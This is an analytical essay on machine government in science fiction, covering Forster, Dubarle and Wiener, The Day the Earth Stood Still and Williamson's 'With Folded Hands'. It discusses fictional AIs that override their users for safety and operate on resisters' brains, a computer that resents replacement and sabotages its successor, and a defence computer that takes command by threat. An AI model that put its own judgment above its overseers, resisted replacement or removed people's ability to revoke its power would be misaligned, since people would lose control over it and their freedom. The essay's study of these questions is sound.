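# Robot Rule in Science Fiction and the Debate over Handing Control to Machines

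## Stories in which machines govern, and the question they raise

Under machine rule, a robot or computer makes and enforces decisions that bind people, as a government does. Science fiction has imagined robots that police the planets, computers that plan the world's economy, and a network that feeds, houses and entertains all of humanity. Some of these machines treat people kindly, some rule by threat, and many do both. By 2026, the idea was also the subject of a dispute about real AI systems.

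The case for such a government usually starts with the complaint that human rulers take bribes, favour their own side and go to war with each other. A machine has no relatives to promote or border to defend, so it might judge better. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), a computer called Vulcan 3 governs the world after a global war, and one passage describes it as impartial, unlike any human. The literary scholar Christopher Sims (2016), in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, compares the novel with Isaac Asimov's robot stories and concludes that the two writers disagree more about control than about competence. A reader may accept that the machine would govern well and still object to having no say. Sims calls himself an undecided voter on the matter.

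Ordinary usage blurs several terms that this debate needs to keep separate. An arbiter is a third party whose decision settles a dispute and binds both sides, as a judge's does. Impartiality means having no stake in the outcome and treating like cases alike. An impartial arbiter can still have bad aims or judge incorrectly. Suppose two villages let a machine divide the water of a river they share. The machine gains nothing either way and applies the same rule to both. If it is instructed to produce the largest total harvest, it may leave the village with the poorer soil dry. If its flow gauge sticks at a high reading, it will allocate more water than the river carries. Neither fault comes from bias or self-interest.

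A machine can also have a stake of its own. Dick's plot depends on an older computer, Vulcan 2, which resents being replaced by Vulcan 3 and works indirectly with the rebels to destroy the newer machine.

Benevolent rule aims at the good of the people it governs, whether or not they consented to it. Under authoritarian rule, people can neither contest the rule nor remove it. A ruler can be both benevolent and authoritarian, much as a good parent is to a small child, because the first term describes the ruler's aims and the second describes whether people can challenge the ruler.

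### Butler, Forster and the technocrats

The fear that machines will rule people is older than the electronic computer. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English satirist Samuel Butler described a country whose people had destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would become their masters. The book grew out of his article "Darwin among the Machines", published under the name Cellarius in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. The worry, as the title suggests, was that machines evolve, improving from one generation to the next, and that people might end up as their attendants. The Erewhonians avoid this by acting while they still can, but they lose what the machines did for them.

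In *The Machine Stops*, by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909), nobody notices a conquest and nobody acts in time. People live underground, each alone in an identical cell, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. A Central Committee of human beings publishes the rules in a Book of the Machine and punishes offenders with Homelessness, which means exposure to the outer air and, as everyone believes, death. The authorities kill infants who seem likely to grow strong. The Committee refuses to let the rebel Kuno father a child, and his mother Vashti cannot obtain the euthanasia she sometimes requests, because deaths may not exceed births. Yet the Committee hardly governs, since according to the narrator it announces great changes without causing them and yields to pressures whose origin no one knows.

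Most people obey the Machine because they could not live without it and no longer know how to run it, so it has little need of the armies used in other stories. It rarely uses force, although the Mending Apparatus, a swarm of white mechanical worms, does drag Kuno back underground after an escape. Every attendant knows his own portion of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. Years before the collapse, Kuno tells his mother, Vashti, "We cannot make it do our will now". When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to a Central Committee that accepts no personal complaints. Later the beds fail to appear, and the officials admit that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The public sympathises and waits. Eventually the communication system fails, then light and air, and the people of the city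 die in its tunnels, although Kuno insists as he dies that the Homeless have survived on the surface.

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Technocracy*, Forster was answering H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which an elite called the Samurai governs. In the 1930s, the American Howard Scott popularized the word "technocracy" for government by qualified experts. He blamed the Great Depression on an arbitrary price system and proposed to value goods by the energy needed to make them, with "energy credits" in place of money. Highly educated people would have to manage such an economy, and so they would have to govern. The publisher Hugo Gernsback brought out a short-lived *Technocracy Review* in February and March 1933, though he had doubts about the scheme. Scott's economic ideas soon disappeared from view, but the word remained in use.

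Writers for the fiction magazines took up the idea of technocracy at once, and often distrusted it. In Eando Binder's *Enslaved Brains* (1934), a government of scientists does nothing but good at first, then turns corrupt and totalitarian and provokes a revolt. In Nat Schachner's "The Robot Technocrat" (1933), an advanced computer that can predict the future helps set up a technocracy. If experts are as corruptible as politicians, a reformer may hope to get their expertise from a machine instead.

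### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

The question took its modern form in a book review that *Le Monde* published on 28 December 1948. The book, which had come out two months earlier, was *Cybernetics*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked during the war on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the review among the very first reactions to the book in the general press, and points out that hardly any real computers existed in the world at the time, and none in France.

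In the French text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle begins by observing that the new devices, such as calculating machines, anti-aircraft predictors and chess-playing machines, all gather data, work on a set problem and deliver a result, which may be a piece of knowledge or a decision. He then imagines a machine that collects figures on production and markets, allows for the average psychology of the population and works out how the situation will probably develop. He even imagines apparatus that covers the whole system of political decisions, either for each of many states or for a single government of the planet. This *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, might make up for the evident inadequacy of politicians and their institutions, for good or for ill.

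Dubarle concedes that human affairs yield only probabilities. But he notes that the anti-aircraft predictor already works with probabilities, and he takes chess machines as evidence that a device can find the most favourable decision, at least within limits. He connects prediction with decision through John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. He treats government as a game with many players and incomplete rules. The state that owns the machine is the best-informed player on every front and the only one that coordinates everyone's partial decisions, so it can, without outside violence, leave any other player a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

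The machine's predictions are hard to keep stable because people react to each result, and their reactions change the rules of the game. Dubarle's example is the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He sees only two conditions under which the predictions could hold. In one, the mass of players is unaware enough for informed players to exploit it, and the informed players may act to keep it unaware. In the other, the mass has enough goodwill to leave its decisions to one or a few arbitrarily privileged players. Both conditions depend on the people being governed, so better hardware would not remove the need for them. Dubarle ends by warning of a political Leviathan that would make Thomas Hobbes's absolute sovereign look like a pleasant joke, a world state in which deliberate injustice is the condition for the "statistical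 happiness of the masses".

Triclot reads this as a dystopia and notes that its author, Dubarle, soon tempered his view. In September 1950, Dubarle wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. In his 1954 revision, he warned that one person or a bloc of people would use governing machines to tighten their control over everybody else. He did not fear that the machine would take power on its own, because it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Leaders might even do without the machine, by adopting political techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought that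 both sides in the Cold War had already reached this point, with machine-like groups of men making policy by a mechanical technique.

This reply weakens impartiality as a reason to let machines govern. A machine may have no stake in a dispute while the people who own it, supply its data and write its instructions have a large one, and its reputation for neutrality then works to their advantage. Wiener also blurred the contrast between machines and human government by describing bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood. In his view, they use people as cogs and levers, and they answer badly posed questions as badly as machines of metal do.

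Wiener saw danger in the machines themselves as well as in their owners. A machine that makes decisions but cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. Wiener compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, because it may make decisions that its makers would not have made or would not accept. In chess, for example, a machine can learn tactics freely within the rules if its designer builds them in as fixed constraints. Without those constraints, a learning machine may change without notice into one that does a totally different task. Wiener advised against letting any machine decide human conduct before examining the laws that govern how it acts.

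Wiener's reassurance about the crudeness of machines was based on those of the early 1950s and is now dated. His related remark that a machine could dominate only a society in which the differences among individuals had disappeared may be dated too. Forster had imagined such a society in 1909, with people almost exactly alike all over the world. Wiener's points about owners and instructions do not depend on the state of the technology.

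### Five questions to put to a machine government

Butler, Forster, Dubarle and Wiener had different worries, which later fiction mixes freely. Five questions help to tell these worries apart.

Stories differ in how the machine gets its power. People may vote for it, build it for some smaller job, submit to it under threat, or drift into dependence, as they do in "The Machine Stops". How it gains power determines whether anybody consented and, just as important, whether those who did knew what they were giving away. Goodwill of the kind Dubarle described means little if the ruler obtained it by deceit.

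Scope is the range of matters the machine controls, from war alone to the whole of life. A machine that decides only questions of war leaves courts, parliaments and families in place, and these can limit the harm from some of its mistakes. Forster's Machine controls daily life down to the size of everyone's bed, and when it fails, no other institution is left to take over.

The instruction the machine follows can also be flawed. Wiener used the monkey's paw to warn that an aim can look harmless when written down and still do great damage when a powerful machine carries it out to the letter. Impartiality doesn't protect against this, because an impartial machine applies the error to everyone alike.

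Revocability, meaning people's ability to take power back after granting it, matters because it lets them recover from a wrong answer to any of the other questions, such as choosing the wrong machine or giving it the wrong instruction. A legal right to take power back may not be enough, since people can lose the practical ability to exercise it.

Any judgment of machine rule has to count what people lose, even when the machine succeeds by its own standard and keeps everyone safe and fed. Some losses, such as lives or privacy, are easy to name, but it is harder to put a value on others, such as useful work, physical risk and the practice of settling one's own quarrels. Sims expects most Americans to side with the hero of *Vulcan's Hammer* and to regard a robot's paternalism as a harm in itself, whatever it prevents.

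The chapters below cover works that each give a different answer to at least one of these questions. In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), robots such as Gort have authority only over aggression. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have authority over every possible source of harm, even in the household. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines steer the world economy while human officials keep their posts. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer takes command by threat. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a rich society that is run by machines and that its citizens are free to leave. In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, a machine acts as judge. In Neal Shusterman's *Scythe* (2016), a machine governs nearly everything, but people have kept the power to kill for themselves.

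## The Day the Earth Stood Still: robots given power over war

In the 1951 American film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a federation of planets has given robots the power to punish war and cannot take it back. Unlike Forster's Machine, which feeds and houses people, these robots act only against aggression. The film took its visitor and his robot from a magazine story published eleven years earlier, in which the robot does not have this role.

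### A servant who turns out to be the master

Harry Bates's *Farewell to the Master* (*Astounding Science-Fiction*, October 1940) opens in a museum, three months after a ship appeared from nowhere in Washington. After two days, a man of godlike appearance walked out, followed by an eight-foot robot of greenish metal. He gave their names as Klaatu and Gnut, and a gunman in a tree shot Klaatu dead. The police found the killer to be mentally unbalanced; he kept crying that the devil had come to kill everyone on Earth. Gnut stopped moving when Klaatu died. The Smithsonian Institution built a new wing around the robot and the ship, and scientists used electric currents, heat, acids and every known kind of ray to try to make sure Gnut would never work again.

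Cliff Sutherland, a news photographer, discovers that Gnut moves at night. The robot has found a way to rebuild Klaatu from a recording of his voice, but the copy lives only a few minutes because the recording was imperfect. Cliff gets the authorities to hand over the original recording equipment so that Gnut can find and correct the flaws. As the robot prepares to leave, Cliff begs him to tell his master, the next Klaatu, that Klaatu's killing was an accident. "You misunderstand," Gnut replies. "I am the master."

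Everyone in the story judges the two visitors' rank by their looks. The museum's recorded lecture calls Klaatu the master, and Cliff never doubts it. Bates gives one clue shortly before the end, when the dying copy of Klaatu speaks of Earth's civilization "and Gnut's". Cliff adds "And yours", and Klaatu gently repeats Gnut's name. Bates never explains how the robot came to rule, how far his rule reaches or whether Klaatu's people could dismiss him. But he shows Gnut grieving for the dead man, carrying his body tenderly and taking no revenge. When Cliff insists that the death was an accident, Gnut answers that he already knew, and he does not blame Earth for what one madman did.

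### From the story to the film

The producer Julian Blaustein began looking for a science fiction story in 1949, after he noticed how well science fiction magazines sold to adults. According to TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, he wanted a story set on Earth because a space adventure would cost too much, and he was drawn to the scene in Bates's story where people fire at a stranger the moment he raises his hand. Twentieth Century-Fox bought the rights for $1,000, half of which went to Bates.

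The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The screenwriter, Edmund North, finished his outline by 25 June 1950, the day the Korean War began, and Blaustein feared that the studio's head, Darryl F. Zanuck, would drop a film about peace during a war. Zanuck thought it good entertainment and went ahead. Blaustein also said he wanted to promote a strong United Nations. The charter of the organization, then five years old, gave each permanent member of the Security Council a veto. Both states with atomic bombs were permanent members, so the Council could not act against either without that state's consent.

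North gave Klaatu a reason for coming, which Bates had withheld. The director, Robert Wise, later said that the whole purpose of the film was for Klaatu to deliver his warning at the end. The film renames the robot Gort and makes him a policeman. It replaces the madman in the tree with a nervous soldier, who thinks a gift for the President is a weapon and wounds Klaatu. Gort melts the army's guns and tanks without hurting their crews, until Klaatu orders him to stop.

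Klaatu asks to address all the world's leaders together. When the President's secretary tells him that their quarrels make this impossible, he refuses to speak to any one nation or group of nations. He takes a room in a boarding house under the name Carpenter and makes friends with a widow, Helen Benson, and her son Bobby. He persuades Professor Barnhardt, a physicist who resembles Albert Einstein, to gather scientists from around the world. To prove his power without killing anyone, he stops electrical equipment all over the Earth for half an hour, sparing essential services. Soldiers hunt him down and shoot him dead, but Gort revives him, and he makes his speech beside the ship. His audience is mostly scientists, who have no authority to accept his terms for any government.

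The film keeps part of Bates's reversal. Gort obeys Klaatu in most things, so he is not the master as Gnut is. But Klaatu reveals that his people have placed themselves under the robots' authority in war alone.

### Klaatu's terms

Klaatu begins with the principle behind any scheme of collective security: "There must be security for all or no one is secure." He says that people who accept it give up no freedom except the freedom to act irresponsibly. He reminds his listeners that their ancestors made laws and hired policemen to enforce them, and says that the other planets have done the same. The planets created a race of robots as their police, which patrol in ships like the one behind him. His comparison makes this arrangement sound more familiar than it is, because a town can dismiss its chief of police and its officers answer to courts.

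Klaatu says the planets have given these robots "absolute power over us" in matters of aggression. The word "us" includes his own world, which would suffer the same penalty as any other if it attacked a neighbour. The robots' power is limited to aggression, but within that scope it is permanent. *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still Part I* (Kozlovic, 2013) quotes Klaatu's statement that "This power cannot be revoked." Later generations therefore cannot withdraw the consent given by the generation that built the robots.

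At the first sign of violence, the robots act automatically against the aggressor. Klaatu mentions no hearing or appeal. He says the penalty is too terrible to risk, which lets his people live without arms or armies and turn to more profitable work. According to TCM's synopsis, a robot guards each planet and acts impartially against aggression. An impartial robot may still judge wrongly, and Klaatu claims only that his people have a system and that it works.

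Klaatu then tells the people of Earth that how they run their own planet is no concern of his, but if they threaten to extend their violence, the robots will reduce Earth to a "burned-out cinder". He leaves them to decide whether to join and live in peace or continue on their present course and face obliteration. Earth's consent would therefore mean much less than that of the planets that designed the system, since no robots were threatening those planets when they decided.

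Klaatu also doesn't make clear what counts as an offence. A war between two nations on Earth would seem to be their own affair, yet he warns against the present course, which so far includes only such wars. Earlier he tells Barnhardt that the danger to other planets will begin when some nation applies atomic energy to spaceships. If building such a ship counts as a threat, the robots have to watch laboratories and factories, and much of how a planet runs itself becomes their concern after all. They would also burn a whole planet for what one of its governments did.

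### Why nobody can call the robots back

The arrangement makes more sense as a commitment device, in which people remove one of their own future options so that others can rely on them. Kozlovic quotes Phillip Gianos, who says that Klaatu's answer is the same as Hobbes's. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people who fear each other cannot trust a promise of peace until a power over all of them can punish whoever breaks it. His sovereign was a person or an assembly with authority over nearly everything, including which opinions people could teach. Klaatu's planets give their robots much less authority, but unlike a human sovereign, the robots cannot pardon an offender or change a foolish law.

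To see how the threat works, suppose two planets each choose whether to attack the other, and each gets a score for how well it does. If both keep the peace, each scores 3. If one attacks a peaceful neighbour, the attacker scores 4 and its victim scores 1. If both attack, each scores 2. The table gives one planet's score, first without the robots and then with robots that always take 3 points from an attacker.

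| The planet's choice | Its neighbour keeps the peace | Its neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 1 |
| Attack, with no robots | 4 | 2 |
| Attack, with a certain penalty of 3 | 1 | −1 |

Without the robots, attacking is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. It brings 4 rather than 3 if the neighbour is peaceful, and 2 rather than 1 if the neighbour attacks. Both planets therefore attack and end up with 2 each, although both could have had 3. The robots' penalty makes keeping the peace the better choice in both cases. Attacking a peaceful neighbour now brings 1, compared with 3 for keeping the peace, and attacking an aggressive one brings −1, compared with 1. Each planet keeps the peace out of self-interest, even if it is no kinder than before, and can expect the other to do the same.

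Attacking gains a planet only 1 point in either case, so if punishment were certain, any penalty above 1 would be enough and obliteration would seem excessive. If the robots catch only some attacks, a would-be aggressor will weigh the penalty by the chance of suffering it. A penalty of 3 then deters only if the robots catch more than a third of attacks, while a penalty of 100 deters if they catch slightly more than one in a hundred. A penalty as severe as obliteration therefore makes up for unreliable policing, as long as it falls only on the guilty.

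A threat to burn a planet is hard to believe when people have to carry it out. Officials might refuse the order, accept an excuse or take a bribe, and an aggressor could gamble on that. A robot that acts automatically removes that possibility. The bargain also depends on the ban on revoking the robots' power, which seems the most alarming clause in the speech, because a planet that wanted a war could otherwise begin by campaigning to have the robots switched off.

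The plot does not quite fit this logic. Klaatu calls Gort off after the first shooting, and he teaches Helen three words, "Klaatu barada nikto", to say to the robot if anything happens to him. She says them after the soldiers kill him. Gort would otherwise have destroyed the Earth, according to Kozlovic's *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still (Part II)* (2014). If a spoken phrase can stop a robot, somebody can still recall it, and a planet that learned the phrase could attack and then use it to escape punishment. North and Wise leave open the possibility that Gort was only guarding an ambassador, and that no phrase can stop him when he is acting as police.

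### The cost of a wrongful punishment

A second difficulty is that the payoffs in the table assume the robots never punish the innocent. Helen's errand in the film gives a reason to doubt this. The whole planet comes close to destruction because a few soldiers shot a visitor they took for a menace. In Bates's story, Gnut faces much the same facts, understands them, and does nothing to the people around him.

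Some invented figures show how the robots' mistakes would affect the arrangement. Suppose that a planet without robots runs a 1% risk of ruinous war each year. Its chance of avoiding such a war for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Suppose also that robots would prevent every war but carry a 0.1% risk each year of destroying the planet by mistake, or about 9.5% over a century. On these figures the planet looks safer with the robots, and someone who expects human governments to keep blundering has a serious argument for them.

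However, the comparison treats the two disasters as equally bad, even though a ruinous war may leave survivors who can rebuild and the destruction of the planet would leave none. If people counted the loss of the planet as ten times worse than the war, the robots' advantage would vanish, because a tenth of the risk would come with ten times the harm. The comparison also covers only a century, which is a short period for a power that nobody can revoke. Over a thousand years, the chance of a fatal mistake would reach 63%.

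The figures also don't account for errors that strike everywhere at once. If a hundred planets each face a 0.1% yearly risk and their robots fail independently, the federation loses a planet about once every ten years on average, and the others can learn from the loss. If all the robots share one design and one hidden fault, the average loss is the same, but it comes from a 0.1% yearly risk of losing all hundred planets together. Human governments make terrible mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. The planets have also given up their arms and armies, so they would have nothing to resist with.

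People can only measure an error rate if they agree on what a correct decision would be. Gary Varner, in Mind Matters' *Enforce the Law With No Bias?*, asks who decides what counts as irresponsible, and whether a robot could recognise self-defence or tell which of two parties is lying. A planet that strikes first because it sees its neighbour's fleet assembling is an aggressor under one definition and a defender under another. A robot that acts at the first sign of violence has to apply one of those definitions immediately. Varner concludes that the robots are not in charge, because their programmers hold the power and answer to politicians.

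Wiener had raised the same worry about the owners of governing machines the year before the film came out. Klaatu's system partly avoids the problem, since nobody can rewrite the robots' orders once their power can't be revoked. But this also makes the first programmers' idea of aggression permanent, including whatever they got wrong or failed to foresee. People who want to prevent abuse of the robots therefore want the orders locked, while those who want to correct the robots' mistakes need the orders to stay open to change.

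### Collective security or a police state

Critics have disagreed for decades about whether the film's ending is hopeful. Booker Horror's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951, Director Robert Wise)* describes it as a courageous statement in favour of peace and cooperation at the height of the Cold War. The film won a Golden Globe for promoting international understanding. This reading fits Blaustein's hopes for the United Nations, and Klaatu's system has a police force that no great power can veto, which the Security Council lacked.

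Others hear Klaatu's speech as a threat. In *Sci Phi Journal*, G. Scott Huggins reads it as an order to trust and submit or die, and cannot see why audiences take Klaatu for the hero. He compares it to massive retaliation, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's policy of threatening to answer aggression with nuclear attack. In Huggins's view, that policy neither earned the world's gratitude nor stopped Soviet aggression, and he cites Hungary as an example. He argues that the film's ending changes only who holds the threat over humanity, giving it to people who don't have to live on Earth.

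Huggins's chronology is slightly off, because Dulles announced his policy of massive retaliation in 1954. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States chose not to carry out its threat. Klaatu's robots exist to remove that choice, so the failure of massive retaliation does not show that they would fail. It does show what their success would require, since a machine enforcing Dulles's policy would have responded to the tanks in Budapest with nuclear war.

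He also says he does not recall anyone else making his complaint, but critics had made it long before. Kozlovic's survey of the literature includes John Brosnan, who wrote in 1978 that placing basic human rights in the custody of a machine admits defeat and smacks of totalitarianism. Cynthia Hendershot called the federation an "interplanetary police state". Mick Broderick suggested that Klaatu's ultimatum could stand for the foreign policy of the United States, which had held a monopoly on nuclear weapons and shown that it would use them. SF Encyclopedia's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* says more mildly that the film's ethics "might be regarded as intemperate".

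Kozlovic thinks Brosnan overstates his case. He argues that Klaatu and Gort mean well, that the planets chose this method for themselves, and that they leave Earth's internal politics alone. This defends the federation's treatment of its founding members well, but it is a weak defence of its treatment of Earth, which did not choose. Kozlovic himself calls the pair harbingers of enlightened despotism, an apt phrase because their rule over war is both benevolent and authoritarian. Even if Gort never fires, peaceful planets remain at the robots' mercy. Philosophers make this objection to domination in general, and it comes up again with Banks's Culture.

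Larry Klaes, in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, asks how any society could develop under such a system. He also wonders whether the machines are really in charge, with Klaatu as a reassuring front. That reading would restore the ending of Bates's story, which the film had toned down.

Robin Murphy distinguishes two meanings of autonomy in *The Day The Earth Stood Still (1951)* (2018), from Robotics Through Science Fiction. Engineers use the word for a machine's ability to handle the details of a task, such as adjusting its steps to avoid falling. The public tends to hear a political meaning, self-government, and expects an uprising to follow. The film's robot, Gort, is autonomous in the engineers' sense because he finds his way, picks targets and makes new plans when soldiers kill Klaatu. He seems politically autonomous because he can destroy a country without permission and has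 nobody to ask for it, but he does nothing outside his programming. Murphy does not expect him to stop enforcing the law on weapons and start running the planet, because he has no program for that role.

Murphy's distinction corrects a common mistake about such stories, because Gort can be dangerous without rebelling or wanting anything. She cites a scheme that Coleman and Han published in 2007, which grades robots by how much initiative their makers delegate to them. At the lowest grade, a robot follows a rigid program. At successively higher grades, it chooses among methods, devises new solutions, changes its goals to suit its role in a team, and finally creates its own roles and goals. Murphy insists that even a robot of the highest grade would have bounds. But those bounds are only as narrow as its instructions, and an order to eliminate aggression gives a capable robot reason to concern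 itself with anything that leads to aggression. In Jones's *Colossus*, a machine built for defence goes on to command everyone.

The religious reading helps explain why so many viewers have trusted Klaatu anyway. Kozlovic sets out the parallels with Christ. Klaatu comes from the heavens with a message of peace, lives among ordinary people under the name Carpenter, and is killed by soldiers, falling with his arms spread. Gort fetches his body from a cell, as if from a tomb, and Klaatu returns to life, speaks to his followers and ascends. North included the parallel deliberately as a private joke, which he kept from Blaustein and Wise, and hoped audiences would absorb it without noticing.

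The Breen Office, which enforced Hollywood's production code, objected to Gort reviving Klaatu because only God could bring him back to life. According to TCM, North, Blaustein and Wise compromised by making the revival temporary and having Klaatu credit the power of life and death to an "almighty spirit". The change limited Gort's power to restore life but left him able to destroy humanity.

Klaatu is easy to believe because he dies for his message and comes back without anger. The Christ allegory encourages viewers to trust the system he represents as well, but it is not evidence that the robots are reliable. Huggins makes a related point when he says that Christ, if his claims are true, at least has the excuse of being God. Klaatu does not claim to be perfect, and he asks people to obey a machine that somebody built.

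### What the 2008 remake did to the arbiter

Fox remade the film in 2008. Scott Derrickson directed, David Scarpa wrote the script, and Keanu Reeves played Klaatu. Scarpa replaced nuclear war with damage to the environment. He cut the closing speech because he thought audiences would no longer sit through a sermon. Derrickson left out Gort's history as a policeman, which he associated with fascism. In the remake, the Americans who capture the robot name it Gort, for "Genetically Organized Robotic Technology". The giant dissolves into a swarm of tiny machines that devour everything people have made.

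The remake removes the police robots that troubled the first film's critics, but it does not make humanity any freer. Klaatu represents a group of civilizations that wants to save the Earth from its inhabitants. They object to how people run their own planet, which the Klaatu of 1951 said was no concern of his. The new Klaatu consults another alien, who has lived on Earth for years and believes that humans will not change, and then lets the destruction begin. Barnhardt pleads that people can change once they reach the edge of disaster. Klaatu relents after he sees Helen and her stepson Jacob reconciled at a grave, and he gives up his human body to stop the swarm. The swarm dies, and electrical equipment stops working all over the world.

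In this version Klaatu himself decides humanity's fate, and people can sway him by argument or by their conduct. This corrects the worst defect of the 1951 robots, since he can call off the punishment. But it also removes the deterrence the robots were meant to provide, because Klaatu announces no rule in time for people to obey it. Humanity's survival depends on what he happens to see of it in a few days.

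## With Folded Hands: robots that protect people from every harm

Klaatu's robots leave people alone until somebody starts a war, but the robots in Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" protect people from every kind of harm, and they see harm in almost anything people do. *Astounding Science Fiction* published the novelette in 1947, four years before the film came out. The robots call themselves humanoids, and each wears its whole instruction, the Prime Directive, on a yellow name plate: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They follow it sincerely and exactly.

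### From the free trial to the operation

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers and owes money to the bank. Walking home, he finds a new shop with no human staff, where a slim black machine greets him by name. It offers him a free home trial and says the humanoids have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. Its booklet shows a woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, and then enjoying herself while a humanoid does the work. Underhill throws the booklet away. The machine tells him it will offer his wife the trial.

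The next morning, another humanoid brings a form to his office that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. It says that this is the most efficient way to control and liquidate private businesses. When he refuses, it answers, "You have no choice, really."

The Institute doesn't need to threaten Underhill, because other people's own decisions leave him no choice. One of his salesmen quits because his own humanoid says he no longer has to work. A customer returns an android that does everything its guarantee promised, because she has seen something better. The bank, which holds a large deposit from the Institute, refuses Underhill another loan.

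Driving home upset, he runs a stop light. A humanoid that is helping the police "temporarily" pulls him over. It has no interest in punishing him, but it tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that there will be no need for police once every person is "completely supervised". He gets home to find a humanoid in his kitchen.

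From then on the humanoids watch everything people do and forbid whatever might endanger them. The sequel's longer list of bans includes tobacco, alcohol, unsupervised sex and even solitude, since a person alone might have an accident. The humanoids also forbid suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who resist or remain unhappy.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, is the humanoids' inventor. On the planet Wing IV, he discovered rhodomagnetics, an imaginary force that can split the atoms of heavy elements. Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) recounts that the discovery set off a war that devastated the planet, and that Sledge built the humanoids out of guilt. He made sure nobody could use them for selfish ends, which also meant nobody could correct them. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years.

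In the apartment over Underhill's garage, Sledge builds a weapon to destroy the central brain on Wing IV, which controls every humanoid. He and Underhill aim it across 109 light years, but it fails. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they tell him afterwards that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. He comes back happy, with no memory of his former life. Underhill hastily assures the humanoid driving him home that he is happy too and needs no operation. Underhill has always enjoyed working with his hands, and early in the story he mends a screen door, but now he sits with them folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

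### Why the humanoids stop obeying

The Prime Directive requires the humanoids to serve, obey and guard, but does not specify what to do when these duties conflict. Underhill can ask for soup without creating a conflict, but if he orders the humanoid out of his house, obeying him would make him less safe. The humanoids settle every such conflict in favour of safety, so they obey only orders that make nobody less safe. When Underhill says he would rather take care of himself, the machine replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

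Few important orders pass that test, because the humanoids compare each risk with the risk if they did the task themselves. Suppose a careful driver has a one-in-a-million chance of injury on each trip, and a humanoid driver would reduce it to one in ten million. The driver may think the pleasure of driving is worth the extra risk, but the directive gives the humanoids no reason to count the pleasure, so any difference in risk decides the matter. If the driver practises until his risk is one in five million, the humanoids still won't let him drive. Whenever they get better at a task, they have a reason to take it away from people who were already doing it safely enough.

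The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm. Anyone who resents being supervised is unhappy, so they have a duty to relieve him, which they do by operating on him. Underhill can sign their form at any time, but nobody can withdraw consent, because a request to be left alone is a request for less protection, which the humanoids cannot grant.

Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the robots as enforcing the directive "gently, impartially, and implacably". They make no exception even for their inventor.

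In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard reads the story as a new look at Isaac Asimov's well-meaning robots, which the magazine's readers already knew. Asimov's Three Laws also rank preventing harm to people above obeying their orders. According to the writer Frederik Pohl, Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, told Williamson that his sequel to the story was the best nontechnical description yet of how real artificial intelligence would probably work.

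In 2024, the novelist Robert Silverberg thought Elon Musk's Optimus robot resembled the humanoids, including their worst drawbacks. But a household robot can look like a humanoid and do the same chores without ruling anyone. The humanoids rule because nobody can override the instruction they follow, and a robot that stops when its owner tells it to does not have that power.

### Could Sledge have worded it better?

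The simplest fix would be to rank obedience above protection. Underhill could then drive his car and send the humanoid away. But a general could order humanoids to attack, and Sledge built them to prevent that kind of harm after people used his previous invention to destroy a planet. The machines would also need a rule for whom to obey when two people gave opposite orders.

Sledge could have told the robots to protect people only from each other. That would still stop war and crime while leaving people free to drink or climb mountains. But much of what people do affects others. Underhill endangers other drivers when he runs the light, a parent's drinking affects the children, and a successful salesman may bankrupt a competitor. Robots that had to prevent all harm to others would again have reason to supervise most of life.

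Another possibility is to have the humanoids ignore small risks, but a risk that is small for one person can be large for a whole population. A one-in-a-million chance of injury on each trip hardly matters to a driver, but over a billion trips it means about a thousand injuries. The brain on Wing IV watches many worlds at once, so somebody would have to tell it whether to use the risk to each person or the total number of injuries.

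If loss of freedom counted as a harm, the humanoids would have to weigh it against safety, as people do, and so decide how much each person's freedom was worth. If they judged the loss by how unhappy it made someone, surgery would still be an easy way to reduce it. Sledge could add a ban on altering anyone's mind without consent, but that would prevent the humanoids from treating a patient too delirious to consent.

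A right to dismiss the humanoids would help most, because people could use it after discovering any other mistake in the wording. It would also let them end the free trial. But this right would weaken the guarantee of peace, as it would have done with Klaatu's robots, and it would be of little use once people had forgotten how to run a bank or drive a truck. To keep the right usable, people would have to keep doing some of this work themselves, even though the humanoids did it better.

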